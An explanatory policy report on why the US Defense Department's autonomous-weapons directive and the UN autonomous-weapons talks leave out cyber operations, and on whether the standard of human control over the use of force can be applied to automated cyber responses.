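# Why autonomous weapons rules leave out cyber operations, and whether human control can be applied to them

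## Autonomous weapons, cyber operations and the two sets of rules

An autonomous weapon picks its own targets and attacks them once a person has switched it on. The US Department of Defense has had a policy on such weapons since 2012, and governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss international rules for them. A cyber operation uses software or network access to spy on, disrupt, alter or damage computers or the things they control. It too can run without a person approving each step. Yet the department's policy does not apply to cyber tools, and the Geneva talks have largely left them out. States discuss their conduct in cyberspace in separate UN meetings, where they have said little about autonomy.

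### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Israeli Harpy is an old, fairly simple loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor picks up a target and then dives into it. It targets radars, which it detects by their transmissions. A crew decides when to launch it and where it will search, but nobody has to pick the particular radar it destroys or watch it dive. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Harpy could do this in the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

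That definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon system that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The system does not have to use artificial intelligence, so even a simple machine can meet the definition if it needs no further action from its operator.

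It can be hard to tell whether an operator has "selected" a target. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator who chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific group, but choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a target, because a model is only a class. So a crew that sends a Harpy to hit whatever air-defence radar is transmitting in a district has chosen a class, and the munition selects the target.

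But if the crew knows of one radar site and times the launch so that no other radar is likely to be within the sensor's reach, the same machine is much like a homing missile that locks on after launch. The directive counts those missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the sensor will find only the chosen target. The word "arguably" is needed because whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on how it is built and partly on how people use it.

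### Approving, supervising and being absent

Military writers usually describe the operator's place in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding, deciding on and striking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the usual phrases about the loop to the Pentagon's categories.

With a human in the loop, a person approves each act. The weapon may track and sort possible targets and steer itself to the chosen one, but it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones' software could keep identifying and hitting those targets after the radio link failed.

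With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive calls this an operator-supervised system, and under its definition the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator of a gun that shoots at incoming missiles may have a few seconds to do this, but software can finish its work in much less time.

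When a human is out of the loop, no person is involved once the weapon is active. Ukrainian intelligence has described one such weapon, the V2U munition, which Russia began using in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without a link to an operator.

One machine can sit at more than one of these levels. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. Turkish Kargu-2 drones may be an example of the reverse. Their manufacturer says that a person is meant to carry out such strikes, but a 2021 UN report described the drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya without a data link. The manufacturer disputes that they were acting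 autonomously. Inspecting a drone could establish what it is able to do, but not how its owners used it. This problem is worse for software, where changing one setting may be enough to remove the need for human approval.

Even when no person is involved at the moment of attack, someone has already chosen the class of target, the area and the hour. The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies to these wider decisions and does not require a person to approve each engagement. Campaigners and many diplomats prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. Neither phrase has an agreed definition.

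### What a cyber operation is

A typical cyber operation begins with a flaw in somebody's software. The attackers write or buy code, called an exploit, that uses the flaw to give them access to the machine. They then choose what to do with that access, such as copying files, changing data, or stopping the machine from working. Other operations need no break-in, as when attackers flood a server with so much traffic that ordinary users cannot reach it.

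*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the term "cyber operations" rather than "cyber weapons" because the field has no standard vocabulary. The term is also preferable because access to a computer, unlike a Harpy's warhead, has several uses. Spying and sabotage may differ only in the last command the intruder types.

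Much of this work is already automated. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which computers had to find and repair flaws in their own code within seconds, a job that usually took months, while probing their opponents' code for weaknesses. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, alleged that the agency had a programme called MonsterMind that was becoming an autonomous cyber system. There were indications that it might also strike back immediately at the source of an attack, and Snowden warned that an error in such a system could start a war by accident. His allegation about a secret programme is weaker evidence than the ordinary commercial practice Vignard describes, in which network defences were by 2017 already responding to threats too fast for anyone to watch in real time.

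Vignard asks at what point an "automated" response of this sort becomes an autonomous one. The Pentagon's test is not very helpful here. A filter that spots a suspicious address and blocks it has selected something and acted on it without an operator, so by that test office networks are full of autonomous systems. Few people worry about them, because it also matters where the software acts and what it does there.

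### A ladder of automated responses

Suppose that a government ministry's network comes under attack from a server abroad, and that defensive software detects the attack. The software could respond in several ways, each more intrusive than the one before:

1. **Block.** It refuses all traffic from the foreign server at the edge of the ministry's network.
2. **Isolate.** It disconnects the ministry's own infected machines from the rest of the network.
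3. **Collect.** It enters the foreign server and copies records that may show who is behind the attack.
4. **Disable.** It shuts the foreign server down, or wipes the programs on it.

Blocking an address and isolating a machine both take place on the defender's own equipment. A block can shut out innocent people who share the address, and isolating the wrong machine can stop a service the public needs. But neither action resembles a use of force against another state, and a ministry that lets software do both unattended mainly puts its own systems and services at risk.

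Collecting is different because the software has entered a computer in another country. This is espionage or close to it. International law does not treat espionage in itself as a use of force, though the intrusion will usually break the law of the country where the server is located, and some governments regard it as a violation of their sovereignty. Software with the privileges to read a server's records may well be able to delete them too, so collecting completes much of the preparation for disabling. An administrator who finds the intruder cannot easily tell which was intended.

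Disabling a server is the response that can amount to force, depending largely on what the server does. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Many governments apply that rule to cyber operations by looking at scale and effects, asking whether the result would count as force if a bomb had caused it. Disabling a server that runs a city's water pumps might meet that test, while disabling a rented server that only sends junk mail almost certainly would not, though it could be unlawful on other grounds. The defending software may be unable to tell these servers apart, because it has only an address and a pattern of traffic, and attackers routinely send their traffic through other people's computers, whose owners may know nothing about it.

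The term "autonomous cyber response" covers software that detects an attack and acts against its apparent source, or against a computer relaying it, without a person approving that action. This includes collecting data from either computer or disabling it, but not blocking the attack or isolating the systems it targets, however fast they happen.

The Pentagon's weapons directive uses a broader idea of force than the Charter does. It covers force that is "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic", so a device that jams a radio without breaking it can count as a weapon. The lack of an explosion is therefore not enough to explain why the directive excludes cyber tools.

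### The law that applies to both

International humanitarian law, which American officials call the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It does not apply in peacetime, when most cyber incidents occur. Three of its principles come up constantly in arguments about autonomy. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* are the steps attackers must take where feasible: checking what the target is, choosing the means likely to do least harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

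A Harpy crew can meet most of these duties before launch. Air-defence radars transmit recognisable signals, which helps with distinction. The munition cannot count the people living beside the radar, so the crew has to address proportionality by choosing the area and time of the attack. These duties are harder to meet in advance when the target is a server, because one machine may carry both military and civilian traffic and its address does not show this. States also disagree about whether disabling a computer without physical damage is an "attack" that triggers these rules.

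In a weapons legal review, a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare before using it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires every party to conduct these reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policies, and the directive restates the review requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

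### Separate policies and separate talks

Directive 3000.09 adds to these legal duties, but it is an internal Pentagon instruction, not a law. It sets the standard of human judgment and requires realistic testing. For certain autonomous weapons, it also requires senior officials to approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need, though the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must now be told of any waiver. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's newer title) 90 days to issue an updated directive. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to work from.

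The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts certain weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014 and then assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 and revises a draft of possible rules called the rolling text. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

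The UN cyber talks are older, going back to 1998, when Russia sponsored the first UN resolution on "information security". From 2004, a series of small expert groups met in private. They confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and recommended norms for state behaviour there. A working group open to all states followed. The Global Mechanism, which Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* describes as a permanent forum, replaced it in 2026. Its agenda covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building between states and help for states with less expertise. How the law applies in practice is still unsettled, and several delegations asked for more work on it at an early meeting. The Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

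Vignard found in 2017 that the Geneva talks and the UN cyber talks had almost no people in common. Different sections of the same foreign ministries followed the two sets of talks, and each treated its technology as though it were developing alone, even though computer code makes physical weapons autonomous.

One question is why the two fields were kept apart. A Pentagon official told reporters in 2023 that it was because other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Even if that is true, those policies may not address autonomy, and the explanation does not account for what happened in Geneva or at the UN. The other question is whether the idea of human control can be applied to cyber operations. It developed around machines like the Harpy, whose crew can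 limit in advance where it flies, for how long, and what sort of object it will strike. But software that responds to an attack by disabling a server abroad may have to act before anyone knows whose server it is.

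## What the Pentagon directive requires and what its cyber exclusion removes

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive lists seven things to which it does not apply. The first is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The other six are unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapon systems. The directive does not define cyberspace capabilities or explain why they are excluded.

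In 2023 the drafters added the last item on the list, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but they also kept the first item, which excludes cyber tools. If no cyber tool could ever be a weapon system, the last item would have been enough, so the drafters apparently thought that the directive would otherwise cover some cyber tools. This is only an inference, since drafters often list things out of caution. The list also excludes unexploded shells, for example, which few people would have mistaken for autonomous weapons. But the inference fits the rest of the text.

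### The 2012 and 2023 wordings

The 2012 version of the directive excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". To be excluded, a tool had to be a cyberspace system and its purpose had to be a cyberspace operation. The 2023 version keeps only one of these conditions, in a looser form.

Dropping the purpose could matter when a cyber tool supports another kind of attack. Suppose a program breaks into an air-defence network and blinds it so that aircraft can bomb the radars. Under the 2012 wording, a lawyer could have argued that the directive applied because the program served an air operation. Under the 2023 wording, the program's purpose is irrelevant.

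The change from "systems" to "capabilities" could also widen the exclusion. "System" suggests something complete, whereas soldiers use "capability" for almost anything that lets them do something, including one function of a larger machine. If a missile carried a module for hacking the radar it was approaching, nobody would call the missile a cyberspace system, but the module might well be a cyberspace capability. This reading also narrows the exclusion in one respect, because it removes only the module from the directive, not the rest of the missile.

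It is doubtful that the drafters meant any of this. In its announcement of the 2023 text, carried by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon described the core of the directive as unchanged. It attributed the revision to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. The drafters also extended the neighbouring exclusion, which had covered only unarmed, unmanned platforms, to unarmed platforms with people on board, so the new cyber wording may have been just tidying. Still, an official deciding whether a new tool needs testing under the directive has to apply the new wording, which covers more than the old.

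### The duties of a covered weapon

If the US Army wanted to buy a munition like the Harpy, the directive would require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. That standard is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. The duties that come with the standard are more concrete.

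The Army would have to test the munition's hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For a radar-hunting munition, this would presumably mean testing against radars that switch off and decoys that imitate them. Testers would also have to look for unanticipated behaviour. After the initial operational tests, any further change to the munition would need checks to make sure the change had not weakened the safety features.

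The munition would have to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it could not, it would have to break off or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time, and the 2023 version added the geographic limit.

The munition's interface would have to make clear to operators which actions the machine will perform and which it leaves to them, show the state of the system, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The staff responsible would also have to be able to audit and explain the technology and the data behind it. The Army would have to protect the munition against tampering and hacking, train its operators, and have lawyers review the purchase and any later modification. If the munition used artificial intelligence, the Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020 would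 also apply, including one that requires people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The cyber exclusion therefore exempts both self-directing software and semi-autonomous cyber tools, whose operators pick every target. Without the exclusion, those semi-autonomous tools would need the same testing and readable controls as a homing missile.

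### Senior review

Because the Harpy-like munition selects its own targets, it would also need two rounds of approval, each from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development. For the second round, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

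In the first review, the three check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look for test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they check that the finished system and its trained operators perform as planned, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does something unintended. An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

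Early research does not need this approval. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, explained that the first review comes before formal development begins, so a program still in the science and technology stage has not reached it.

Four kinds of weapon skip senior review altogether:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target only equipment;
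- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

They remain subject to the directive's other duties, including testing and legal review.

The 2012 directive let the deputy secretary waive senior review for urgent military need, but it expressly excepted the legal review from that waiver. The 2023 text drops the exception. It separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not mention that requirement. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision that requires the secretary to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

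Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders can work out which requirements the cyber exclusion removes on paper, but not how much scrutiny cyber tools would have received without it.

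### What a cyber tool would have faced

Suppose the directive had no cyber exclusion and the Pentagon owned the software at the top of the ladder of responses, the defensive software that detects an attack on a ministry and shuts down a server abroad without human approval.

The directive would apply only if the software were a weapon system. Software that merely blocks traffic or isolates the defender's own machines would probably not be one. Software that disables other people's computers is more likely to count as one. It would not be exempt merely because it causes no deaths or physical damage, since the directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force.

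The next step would be to decide whether the software was autonomous or semi-autonomous. It might count as semi-autonomous if it attacked only hostile servers that an operator had approved in advance. Just Security describes a difficulty with drones sent against a particular formation of tanks that has scattered by the time they arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. Because attackers change servers, software that followed an attack from an approved server to an unapproved one would raise the same question, perhaps within seconds of being switched on.

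If the software did count as autonomous, its developers would have looked for an exemption from senior review. The exemption for supervised defence covers local defence that intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks". A flood of junk traffic is a saturation attack of a sort, but shutting down a computer in another country is interception only in a loose sense. The exemption also mentions "networked defense", but this refers to a weapon that protects a base from somewhere else. The operator would also have to be able to stop the software before it did unacceptable damage, which may be impossible if it finishes in under a second.

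The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment fits cyber tools better. A server is equipment, and switching it off remotely is not kinetic. To qualify, a weapon must also comply with the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons, and it is unclear how that policy would treat software. Even so, a tool that could only knock ordinary computers offline would have had a fair case for skipping senior review. The case would have been much weaker for a tool that could not distinguish a server sending junk mail from one running a city's water pumps, because its developers could not promise a non-lethal result.

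So for some cyber tools, the exclusion may remove little or no senior review. But it also removes all the directive's other duties, three of which would have been demanding.

One requirement is the limit on time and area. A time limit is easy to program, but an area limit is harder because an internet address is an unreliable guide to where a machine is. A developer might have had to use a list of permitted networks instead. Software that could not stay within the limits would have had to stop or consult an operator. A person would then have seen some of the most worrying cases, in which an attack seems to come from a network that nobody had considered.

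Without the cyber exclusion, testing would have had to include deception, because the directive counts spoofing, decoys and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of a weapon's failure. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An attacker who routes traffic through a bystander's computer, and so tricks the software into shutting that computer down, has caused an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition required the force to result in damage, but the 2023 one does not, so knocking a bystander's server offline for an hour would arguably count even if the server came back intact.

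The duty to check changes would probably have been the most burdensome. A munition's software may change a few times a year, but a hacking tool may need constant changes because it relies on particular flaws that the owners of the target computers keep repairing. Each change would have required checks that the safety features still worked. If the tool needed senior review, a substantial change to its algorithms or targets could have sent it back to the three officials. If the Pentagon wanted to use such tools quickly, it had a practical reason to avoid these requirements, though this may not have been the drafters' reason.

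Elsewhere, the directive treats cyberattacks as a danger to weapons. Testers must check that an American drone can survive an enemy's attempts to hack it, but the directive does not require such testing of the software that American operators would use to hack an enemy's drone. The law of war and other Pentagon policies still apply to that software.

### Jammers and drones that carry malware

A jammer drowns out radio signals with stronger ones. One that selects which enemy radios to jam without human input is about as close to a cyber weapon as a physical device can be, because it may injure nobody, damage nothing, and stop affecting the enemy as soon as someone turns it off. The 2012 directive nevertheless covered such devices. It gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example of the non-lethal, non-kinetic force that could skip senior review, and it defined electronic attack as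 the use of electromagnetic energy, among other means, to degrade or destroy an enemy's ability to fight. The 2023 text omits the example and the definition but keeps the exemption. An autonomous jammer therefore has to meet the directive's standards for testing, controls and human judgment, and can skip only the senior review.

Now suppose that software gets into the same radio network and switches the radios off. The directive does not apply to the software at all, even though it has the same target and effect as the jammer.

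Some devices use both means. One might transmit a radio signal carrying false commands that make an enemy drone land. Like a jammer, it uses electromagnetic energy, but it works by getting the drone's computer to accept the commands. Under the 2012 wording, its makers would have had to argue that the whole device was a cyberspace system. Since 2023, they have only needed to call it a cyberspace capability, which is easier, although an official could reasonably reply that it is still a form of electronic attack.

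A drone that delivers malware is harder to classify. Such a drone might choose a command post, land on its roof, and use a short-range radio to infect the wireless network inside. The directive excludes both parts of this system, since the malware is a cyberspace capability however it is delivered, and the drone without it is an unarmed aircraft. An official could object that the two together make a weapon that applies non-kinetic force. That objection would have been stronger under the 2012 wording, which excluded "cyberspace systems", a term that hardly fits a drone. The current text probably does not cover the drone, even if the malware could do serious physical harm.

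If engineers add a small warhead that the drone can aim by itself, the directive applies to the drone and the warhead, and the three officials have to approve both. The directive probably still doesn't cover the malware.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that finds and strikes radars by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Yes | No |
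| Jammer that chooses which enemy radios to block | Yes | No, if the force is non-lethal and only equipment is the target |
| Software that switches off the same radios through their network | No | No |
| Drone that carries only malware | Probably not | No |
| Drone that carries malware and a warhead it aims itself | Yes, but probably not to the malware | Yes, for the drone and warhead |

These answers are readings of the text, and the Pentagon may have decided such cases differently in private.

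### The overdue update

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that ordered the update, on 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. Until a revised directive is public, nobody outside the government can tell whether it will keep the cyber exclusion or how it will word it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with other plans for autonomy. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on preparations for the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed about two months earlier.

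The memorandum does not mention the exclusion. It requires the new directive to respect the chain of command and to fit the administration's general policy on military and intelligence AI, which favours faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A directive revised to fit that policy might well leave cyber tools out again. But the policy also calls for all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with no exception for cyber. It defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. This would cover an AI-driven hacking tool even if the directive still excluded it, though the policy is much less specific than the directive's tests and approvals.

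The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, but the 2012 version had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years, so the main change is the shorter interval. Annual reviews would give the Pentagon regular chances to reconsider the cyber exclusion if anyone pressed it to.

Public debate has so far focused on issues other than the cyber exclusion. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions about friendly fire, harm to civilians, enemy manipulation of weapons and the risk of losing access to foreign bases (Gallego, 2026). None concerned cyber tools. Just Security wants the update to clarify what counts as a specific group of targets and how the directive treats AI agents that plan and carry out military tasks. CSIS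 would go further and treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would make the cyber exclusion more important. If software broke into a phone network to locate a commander and passed the position to a drone, the Pentagon would have to decide whether to treat it as a weapon system or as an excluded cyberspace capability.

The department has described the current rules inaccurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted an official in June as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve autonomous weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update because he trusted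 the military to want reliable weapons, and he thought Congress could do more good by writing human decision-making about force into law.

### The defense bills for 2027

Congress has been considering that through the annual defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The armed services committees of both chambers approved versions for fiscal 2027 in June 2026. Each chamber has to pass its own bill before the two negotiate a common text for the president to sign, as MeriTalk explained. No final act appears to have become law by early December.

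The Senate committee's version of the bill would turn much of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its action, and fall back on manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the existing review process into statute, so that the Pentagon could not drop it by issuing a new directive, and would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

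The Pentagon's office for operational testing would do much of the testing, and Liang notes that its proposed budget is down by two-thirds. The committee otherwise supported autonomous weapons and urged the department to take full advantage of them.

The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI and to consider many of the same issues. It leaves the details to the department, presumably including the cyber exclusion.

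Neither Liang nor NOTUS describes any provision on autonomous cyber tools in the Senate version. Whether it would cover them depends on how the final act defines the systems it regulates. If Congress only gives the directive's review process the force of law, that process will probably keep its present scope, and the exclusion would then have a statutory basis. The Senate provisions on military AI are broader. According to NOTUS, they would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. An AI system that planned a cyberattack might fall under that rule if "attack" includes operations against computers. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, seems less likely to cover cyber operations, because few of them are lethal. It would keep humans in authority over the lethal use of force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly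 amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

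## Why the Pentagon left cyber out

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *Army of None* (2018), he writes that the group left cyber out because its members expected the Pentagon's bureaucracy to make any new policy on autonomy difficult to create. Including cyber operations would have made the task far more complicated, and the group would very likely have ended up with no policy at all. According to Scharre, the group did not think autonomous cyber weapons were uninteresting or unimportant.

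Vignard had reported much the same a year earlier, in a footnote to her UN paper, citing unnamed people familiar with the directive's development. They described the exclusion as a pragmatic decision, not one based on a principle about how to classify weapons. They said that dealing with the special problems of cyber would have delayed the directive, which the Pentagon urgently needed to clarify policy on new robotic systems.

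The two accounts differ slightly. Vignard's sources describe a risk of delay, which suggests that the drafters could have dealt with cyber given more time, but Scharre describes a risk of total failure, which suggests that the drafters doubted the department could agree on cyber at all.

These two accounts are the best evidence about the 2012 decision because they come from people who were involved in it or close to it. They may not be independent, though, since Scharre may have been one of Vignard's unnamed sources. Both also date from at least five years after the decision, and neither cites a memo or draft from the time. Still, Scharre's account isn't especially flattering to his group. He could have defended the exclusion by arguing that hacking tools aren't weapons or that other rules covered them, but he admits that the group passed over a subject it considered important because it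 was too hard.

### What made cyber too hard

The drafters of the 2012 directive had no earlier policy to copy; *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) calls it the world's first policy on such weapons. While they were working, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, urged the department in the summer of 2012 to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when the directive came out. This advice helps to explain why a policy on robots seemed urgent.

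*Army of None* does not list the cyber problems that worried the group, but the chapter around Scharre's explanation suggests what some of them may have been. Experts do not agree on what a cyber weapon is, and a great deal of malware already runs by itself, copying itself from one machine to the next. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected an estimated 8 to 15 million computers without anyone having to choose each one. People still wrote its updates. To collect them without defenders cutting the link, the worm generated hundreds of new internet domain names each day, only one of which led back to its makers.

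A definition based on selecting and engaging targets is hard to apply to such a program. Each copy of the worm finds its own victims, which sounds autonomous, but its makers still control how it changes. The drafters would have had to decide whether every self-copying program was an autonomous weapon, and whether the commander who released it was responsible for engagements by millions of copies. Drones and missiles do not copy themselves, so the drafters could avoid these questions by limiting the policy to physical weapons.

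The drafters would also have needed advice from specialists, and presumably their agreement. *Army of None* describes cyberwarfare as poorly understood outside a small community of experts, partly because so much of it is secret.

That agreement might have been hard to get. When Scharre later interviewed senior defence officials for the book, he found they were more willing to accept autonomy in cyberspace than in most other fields but disagreed about how much. Brad Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, saw a role for autonomy only in defence. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense and two levels above Tousley, was willing to let a machine launch a cyber counterattack. He compared this to Aegis, the Navy's system for shooting down incoming missiles.

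Work also said the counterattack could go wrong by disabling an industrial control system, or by making an aircraft crash when nobody had decided to shoot one down. He thought automatic safeguards and human oversight could manage the risk. The interviews took place after the directive came out, so they cannot show what officials thought in 2012. But if two officials in the same chain of command still disagreed about machine counterattacks several years later, Scharre's claim that including cyber could have blocked the whole policy is easier to believe.

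Scharre writes that the difficulty was bureaucratic, which suggests resistance from other offices, but he doesn't say which ones. Officials who ran cyber operations may have wanted to keep their own rules or avoid anything that slowed them down. Other explanations for the exclusion may therefore be part of Scharre's, since they could be why agreement on cyber would have been so hard, but the evidence for them is weaker.

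### Separate rules and secrecy

In October 2012, a few weeks before the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a classified policy on cyber operations. It set up a separate process that gave several departments a say over these operations. By leaving cyber out of its own directive, the Pentagon avoided having to write rules that fit with that process and publish them while the president's policy was secret.

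This is a plausible inference from the timing, but neither Scharre nor Vignard's sources mention the presidential policy. The two documents may have come out close together by chance, and the working group may have decided to leave cyber out long before October. Secrecy does not fully explain the decision either, since the Pentagon could have put rules for cyber tools in a classified annex to a public directive.

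This explanation has one advantage over the others because a Pentagon official later gave a version of it on the record. In 2023, Horowitz told reporters that other policies governed cyber systems. But he was explaining a decision made that year, and he prefaced his remark about the original exclusion with "I believe", so he was not speaking as a witness to the 2012 drafting. As an explanation for the 2012 exclusion, the existence of separate rules ranks second, well behind the one the drafters gave.

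### Speed and Plan X

Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* suggested another reason almost immediately, in November 2012. It reported that the exclusion gave military programmers more freedom to automate cyber operations so that officials could launch them faster. It linked this to the Pentagon's wish to respond to threats in real time and its shortage of specialists who could run operations by hand.

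Its main evidence was Plan X, a DARPA programme to build a command system for planning and launching cyber operations. In a newly published solicitation, DARPA asked bidders how planners could mark actions that "could be autonomously executed without operator monitoring". It also asked how a mission's program could keep running by itself if communications failed or became unreliable.

The solicitation is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted more automation in cyber operations when it issued the directive, but much weaker evidence that the drafters excluded cyber operations for that reason. Nextgov quotes no official who gave speed as the reason and mostly describes what the exclusion would allow. Plan X may not have needed the exclusion. A planner who marks certain steps to run unwatched has made a human decision about them in advance, which the directive allows. The exclusion would have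 spared Plan X the directive's tests and possibly its senior review, which might have saved a lot of time, but nobody involved in the drafting has mentioned this.

Speed also doesn't explain why the drafters treated cyber differently from other fast weapons. Work named electronic warfare, cyberwarfare and missile defence together as fields in which a machine might have to make targeting decisions. The 2012 directive covered missile defences and autonomous jammers but exempted many of them from senior review, though its other requirements still applied. The drafters could have treated cyber tools the same way, but they excluded all of them, including slow tools whose operators choose every target. The constant updates that hacking tools need might explain the difference, but that too is a guess about the drafters' reasoning.

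The presidential policy also complicates the argument from speed. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, reports complaints from several officials that the policy's approval process slowed or stalled cyber operations. The government as a whole would probably not have adopted such a process in the autumn of 2012 if it had wanted faster cyber operations above all else. But the Pentagon and the White House may have wanted different things, and a slow approval process outside the Pentagon's control gave it more reason not to add one of its own.

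In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen reads the policy differently, as recognising that dozens of militaries already use some kinds of autonomous weapon, including cyber weapons and missile defences, and that this use is broadly accepted. This explanation has the least support of those considered here. Allen is interpreting the policy and does not cite anyone who drafted it. His reading may explain why the Pentagon was comfortable with lighter rules for both kinds of weapon, but it does not explain why missile defences stayed under the directive and cyber weapons did not.

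### Why officials kept the exclusion in 2023

By 2023 the drafters' original reason was much weaker. The Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons for ten years, so a dispute over cyber no longer risked leaving it without one. Officials changed the exclusion's wording, so they did look at it again, but they still kept it.

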